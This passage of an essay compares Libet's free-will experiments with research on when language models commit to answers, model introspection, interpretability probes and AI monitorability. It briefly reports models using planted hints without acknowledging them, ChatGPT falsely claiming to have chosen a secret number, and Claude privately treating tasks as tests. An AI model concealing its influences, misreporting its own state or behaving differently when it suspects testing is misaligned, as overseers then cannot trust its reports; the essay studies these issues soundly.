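| Precursor | A drift in the EEG, a pattern in a scan, or a change in how neurons fire | The hidden state at the end of the prompt |
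| Deliberation | Weighing reasons, if the task offers any | Computation inside the layers, along with any written reasoning |
| Commitment | On the late-decision account, the moment when activity crosses a threshold | The point after which the model's preferred answer stops changing |
| Report | The clock position that a person remembers after moving | The model's answer to a question about its own processing |

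### Where the comparison breaks down

A model's written reasoning differs from the clock reports in Libet's experiment, although researchers compare both with an internal signal. Libet's participants reported after they had moved, so their reports could not have affected the movement. A model writes its reasoning before its answer and can use the reasoning to compute the answer.

Written reasoning is text, not conscious thought, and a program could produce it without having any experiences. It is more like the working a person writes on paper. Most people need paper for 647 × 382 but not for 6 × 7, and someone may also write out neat working after finding the answer another way.

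"Before" also means different things in the two cases. Libet's brain signal began before people noticed an urge to move. The hidden state at the end of a prompt comes before the model's first written word, but after the model has processed the whole question through its layers. That processing may itself be deliberation, in which case a successful probe has detected its result. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can perform before the first word, which helps explain why models fail some long calculations unless they write down intermediate results.

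Commitment is easier to measure in a model. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) uses the probabilities a model assigns to a small set of possible answers. It defines commitment as the first point where the eventual answer leads by a sufficient margin and then stays ahead until the text reveals it. If that happens at token 40 and the text reveals the answer at token 52, the model committed 12 tokens early. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies a similarly strict rule. The models could often give the correct answer straight after the prompt, but then became less able to do so partway through their reasoning, and mostly committed to it only near the end.

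Asking a model for an answer partway through its reasoning may also prompt it to produce one it had not yet reached. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment that interrupted models with two differently worded requests for an answer. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. If the models had settled on an answer that early, the wording should have made little difference.

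### A perfect forecast by exact replay

Suppose a company runs a model at noon and records its answer. At one o'clock it runs a copy with the same weights, prompt and random seed (the number that fixes the random draws used to pick tokens). If the hardware also does the arithmetic in the same order, the second run will produce exactly the same text. The noon record is therefore a perfect forecast, made before the second run began, and is far more accurate than any forecast from brain activity.

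But the forecast doesn't show that the reasoning in the second run had no effect. Suppose the model is asked for 17 × 24, writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and answers 408. Changing 340 to 350 in the second run would test whether the model uses that step. The noon record would predict the unaltered run perfectly whether or not it does.

A sceptic could object that the first run had to do all the reasoning to make this forecast, whereas a probe can predict an answer without doing so. The distinction is fair, but the probe's prediction shows only that an observer can take a shortcut to the answer. The model may still need to do the reasoning to reach it.

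*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) defines a thought as hidden information that influences a model's output but is not a deterministic function of the observable input. This definition is meant to separate thoughts from reflexes and fixed habits. But a person who carefully adds the same column of figures twice should get the same total, and we would still call that thinking.

### Lessons on method for AI research

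Researchers who average only the EEG recordings that ended in a movement can mistake chance fluctuations for preparation. They make a similar selection when they search a model's finished reasoning for the last time its answer changed. Datta and colleagues did this on harder benchmarks and found that about 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change, but that change can be identified only once the reasoning is finished.

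*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* describes a test that stopped models as soon as their interim answers agreed. These early answers were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the models finished reasoning. Stopping early worked better with Datta and colleagues' probe on easier tasks.

Forecasts also need a proper baseline. In the scanner experiments, people's previous button presses predicted their next one about as well as the scans did. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that, before any reasoning, models choosing between moving up, down, left and right gave an average probability of 0.34 to the move they eventually made, compared with 0.25 if they had favoured all four equally. But the average was 0.66 when they went right, 0.37 when they went left, and only 0.14 when they went up or down.

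A fixed preference for going right could raise the overall average above 0.25 without containing any information about a particular decision. But if the preference never varied, the four figures would be the model's fixed probabilities for the four moves and would add up to 1. They add up to 1.31, which suggests that the early preference contained some information about individual decisions, though comparing 0.34 with 0.25 exaggerates the amount.

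A signal that precedes a choice need not cause it, so showing that it does requires intervening on the signal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that makes partial progress on interpreting a language model's hidden states. It trains one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which pushes the descriptions to include information about the state.

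*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes how this method helped explain a strange reply from an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A user wrote a sad message in English at 3 a.m. that mentioned a glass of vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions of its hidden states described the user as a native Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared, and changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not remove this association. Anthropic then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

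Changing the drink was an intervention, and it showed that the word "vodka" did not fully explain the Russian reply. The model could have learned the behaviour from its training examples. To confirm that the hidden state caused the reply, researchers would still have to suppress that state and see whether the model answered in English.

The last lesson is to keep arbitrary choices separate from choices made for reasons. Libet asked for arbitrary choices, whereas most AI experiments use questions with better and worse answers. Asking a model to think of a secret number is closer to Libet's task. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) reports five number-guessing games in which ChatGPT claimed each time to have picked a number. When the experimenter later asked for the number, ChatGPT made one up in four of the games and claimed to have forgotten it in the other. The paper argues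 that ChatGPT had never picked a number.

Five games is a very small sample, but the result is plausible given how language models work. A model computes its hidden states from the text so far, and the sentence "I have picked a number" doesn't contain a number. The hidden states could still strongly favour one, but then the model would favour the same number whenever the text was the same. *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* suggests testing for this by checking whether a model's probabilities are concentrated on one option after it claims to have chosen rock, paper or scissors. Evidence that models settle easy questions early therefore doesn't show that they settle arbitrary choices early.

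### Can a model report when it settled on an answer?

ChatGPT claimed to have chosen a secret number when it had not, so a model's account of when it made a choice deserves at least as much doubt as its account of whether it made one. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) gives a similar example. GPT-5.1 claimed to be thinking of a secret word, but when asked to be honest, it replied that it had no stored word and had been role-playing. That reply is also only a report and would need checking against the model's hidden states.

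To check a report of when a model settled on an answer, researchers would need to know the true time. In the closest experiments, researchers ask models about a change that the researchers made themselves. These experiments are more like the part of Libet's experiment in which students timed a pulse on the skin than the part in which they timed an urge.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic that added a vector representing a concept, such as "all caps", to a model's internal activations. At the best layer and vector strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the added concept about 20% of the time. In the clearest cases, the model reported a change before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may make up other details in their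 reports.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked Claude whether it had meant to write the word. Claude normally called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also added the concept of bread to the hidden states before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. This shows that Claude's report depended on an earlier internal state and that researchers could make the report wrong. According to Wegner's theory, people can make a similar mistake about their own actions.

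The closest counterpart to a clock report comes from Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They changed the hidden state at one of ten positions in a prompt, or made no change, and asked the model which position they had changed. The text was identical in every case. Chance was 10%, and the three models scored the following averages across six ways of labelling the positions:

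| Model | Named the changed position | Correctly reported no change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Results varied widely around the averages. With one set of labels, Llama correctly reported no change only 13% of the time. The tests also used only concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so scores for other concepts would probably be lower. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports up to 88% accuracy at finding which of ten sentences the researchers had altered, but this was the best result across many layers and strengths.

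Zou and colleagues also found parts of the model that help produce the report. Changing the output of one group of components affected whether the model reported any change. Redirecting one or two other components towards a different position usually made the model name that position instead, so the report depended on internal information about location. But locating a change made by someone else is different from noticing when its own answer became settled, which may happen gradually.

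Critics doubt that such results show introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection requires a model to represent something about its own internal states, not merely react to an unusual one. They added a condition in which the prompt steered a model towards a concept without any direct change to its hidden states. Four models often mistook this for an internal alteration, even when the instructions explained the difference. They conclude that the models detect that something is odd without recognising that someone has changed their hidden states.

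Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an oddity can count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change in the right way. Their models were not just detecting the size of the change, because they could not name the position when the change was random but equally large. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that the models represent their own states as such. The remaining disagreement is partly about what should count as introspection.

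A model may also infer its state from its own text. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly judged its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. The paper counts this as a "lightweight" form of introspection. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that a different model can judge the temperature just as well from the same text. People who infer an intention from the movement they have just made would be doing something similar.

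A system that gives a wrong report may still contain the correct information. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model that usually reported no changes to its hidden states when they had been altered, although those states contained clear signs of detection. Given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model reported 39.9% of the alterations, up from 0.3%, with hardly any more false alarms. The decision time that participants report (W) also depends on their instructions, but much less.

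A model can also make good choices without being able to explain them accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), small models learned to make good decisions while their descriptions of their own preferences became misleading. A 32-billion-parameter model came to describe its preferences fairly accurately during further training, though nobody had trained it to do so.

### What to trust written reasoning for

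Written reasoning is most useful when a model can't solve the problem without it. The text then usually contains intermediate results that the model needs and a reader can check. It is a poorer guide to what influenced an answer the model could have given immediately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when researchers planted hints in prompts, models used the hints but usually didn't acknowledge them in their reasoning.

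An explanation can be true even if the decision was predictable before the model wrote it. Suppose a bank's model recommends rejecting a loan and writes that the applicant's income is too low. A probe might have predicted the rejection before the model wrote anything, but the income was already in the prompt and may well have been the reason. The bank can test this by raising only the income. It should also change details the explanation omits, such as the applicant's postcode.

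A monitor that relies on a stated action to stop harmful behavior will usually detect the choice after the model has committed to it, though it may still be in time to block the action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a direction appeared as the answer 29 times before the models had committed to a move and 1,751 times afterwards. Before commitment, 68% of the sentences described the situation, compared with 29% afterwards.

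A model's hidden states can reveal information that its text leaves out. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, reports signs that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated a task as a test without mentioning it. These signs appeared on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark but in under 1% of real conversations. The low rate in real conversations suggests that the tool used to read the hidden states doesn't describe everything as a test. Real coding tasks would make a fairer comparison, since ordinary conversations differ from benchmark problems in many ways besides not being tests.

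The need for such tools is growing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that many monitoring methods are new and that some of the most useful could become less effective. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

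In the same update, from December 2026, Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving practical, but fully explaining how a model works has been difficult. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of the monitors for its deployed models, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Training rewards descriptions from which the hidden state can be reconstructed, but these descriptions can still contain false statements. They are most useful as a source of hypotheses to test in other ways, as Anthropic did when it searched the training data after the Russian reply.

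### Forecasts, agency and responsibility

Predictability alone tells us little about whether an AI system is an agent, since neither a predictable thermostat nor an unpredictable die is one. Many philosophers ask instead whether the process behind an action responds to reasons. A model that passes the exact-replay test could still respond to reasons, for example by cancelling a purchase when it learns that the price has doubled.

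Philosophers disagree about whether responding to reasons is enough for free will. In Feltz and colleagues' book, Eddy Nahmias, Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall argue that choices must also matter to the agent, which requires feelings such as joy, disappointment and guilt. On their view, a robot that behaved exactly like a person but felt nothing would not have free will. Daniel Dennett, by contrast, suggests that creatures without consciousness could evaluate themselves rationally and respond to reasons, and that this may be enough for freedom. Neil Levy holds that moral responsibility requires awareness of the facts that make an action right or wrong. By awareness, he means that the information is available for reasoning and report, which need not involve feeling anything.

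Nahmias, Allen and Loveall also studied what ordinary people think. In their first experiment, 324 students read about either humans or robots that looked and behaved just like humans. The students attributed less free will and less moral responsibility to the robots. Whether the robots had learned from experience or had been programmed with everything they needed made no detectable difference. The result gives no sign that advance programming was the main reason the students gave robots lower ratings, although they may have assumed that all robots are programmed, and being programmed in advance is not the same as being predictable.

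In the second experiment, 278 students read either that the robots were conscious or that they were not. Students attributed slightly more free will to robots described as conscious (*p* = 0.05), but not significantly more moral responsibility. In a statistical analysis, students' beliefs about the robots' emotions accounted for the whole effect on free will, while beliefs about sensations such as smell did not help explain it. An earlier study by Joshua Shepherd, which used a robot that either stole or returned a wallet, had found an effect on both free will and moral responsibility.

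This last result suggests that people link free will to caring about what happens. But the researchers measured beliefs about emotions without varying them independently, so some other belief could have influenced both answers. A stronger test would describe some robots that have sensations but no emotions, and others that have emotions but no sensations. Even that test would show only how people judge robots, not whether any robot has free will.

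Predicting an AI system's decisions doesn't settle whether it is conscious either. A person whose brain activity scientists could fully predict would still feel pain. Theories of consciousness are based on other features. For example, *A Modular Theory of Subjective Consciousness for Natural and Artificial Minds* (Gillon, 2025) proposes that consciousness depends on how a system combines and evaluates information, and that engineers could build such a system. This speculative theory does not require the system to be unpredictable. Lindsey does not take the introspection experiments to show that Claude has subjective experience.

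Forecasts of an AI system's behavior affect the responsibility of the people who build and use it. If a company can predict that its model will delete a customer's files and releases the model anyway, the company has less excuse for the loss, whether or not the model is an agent.
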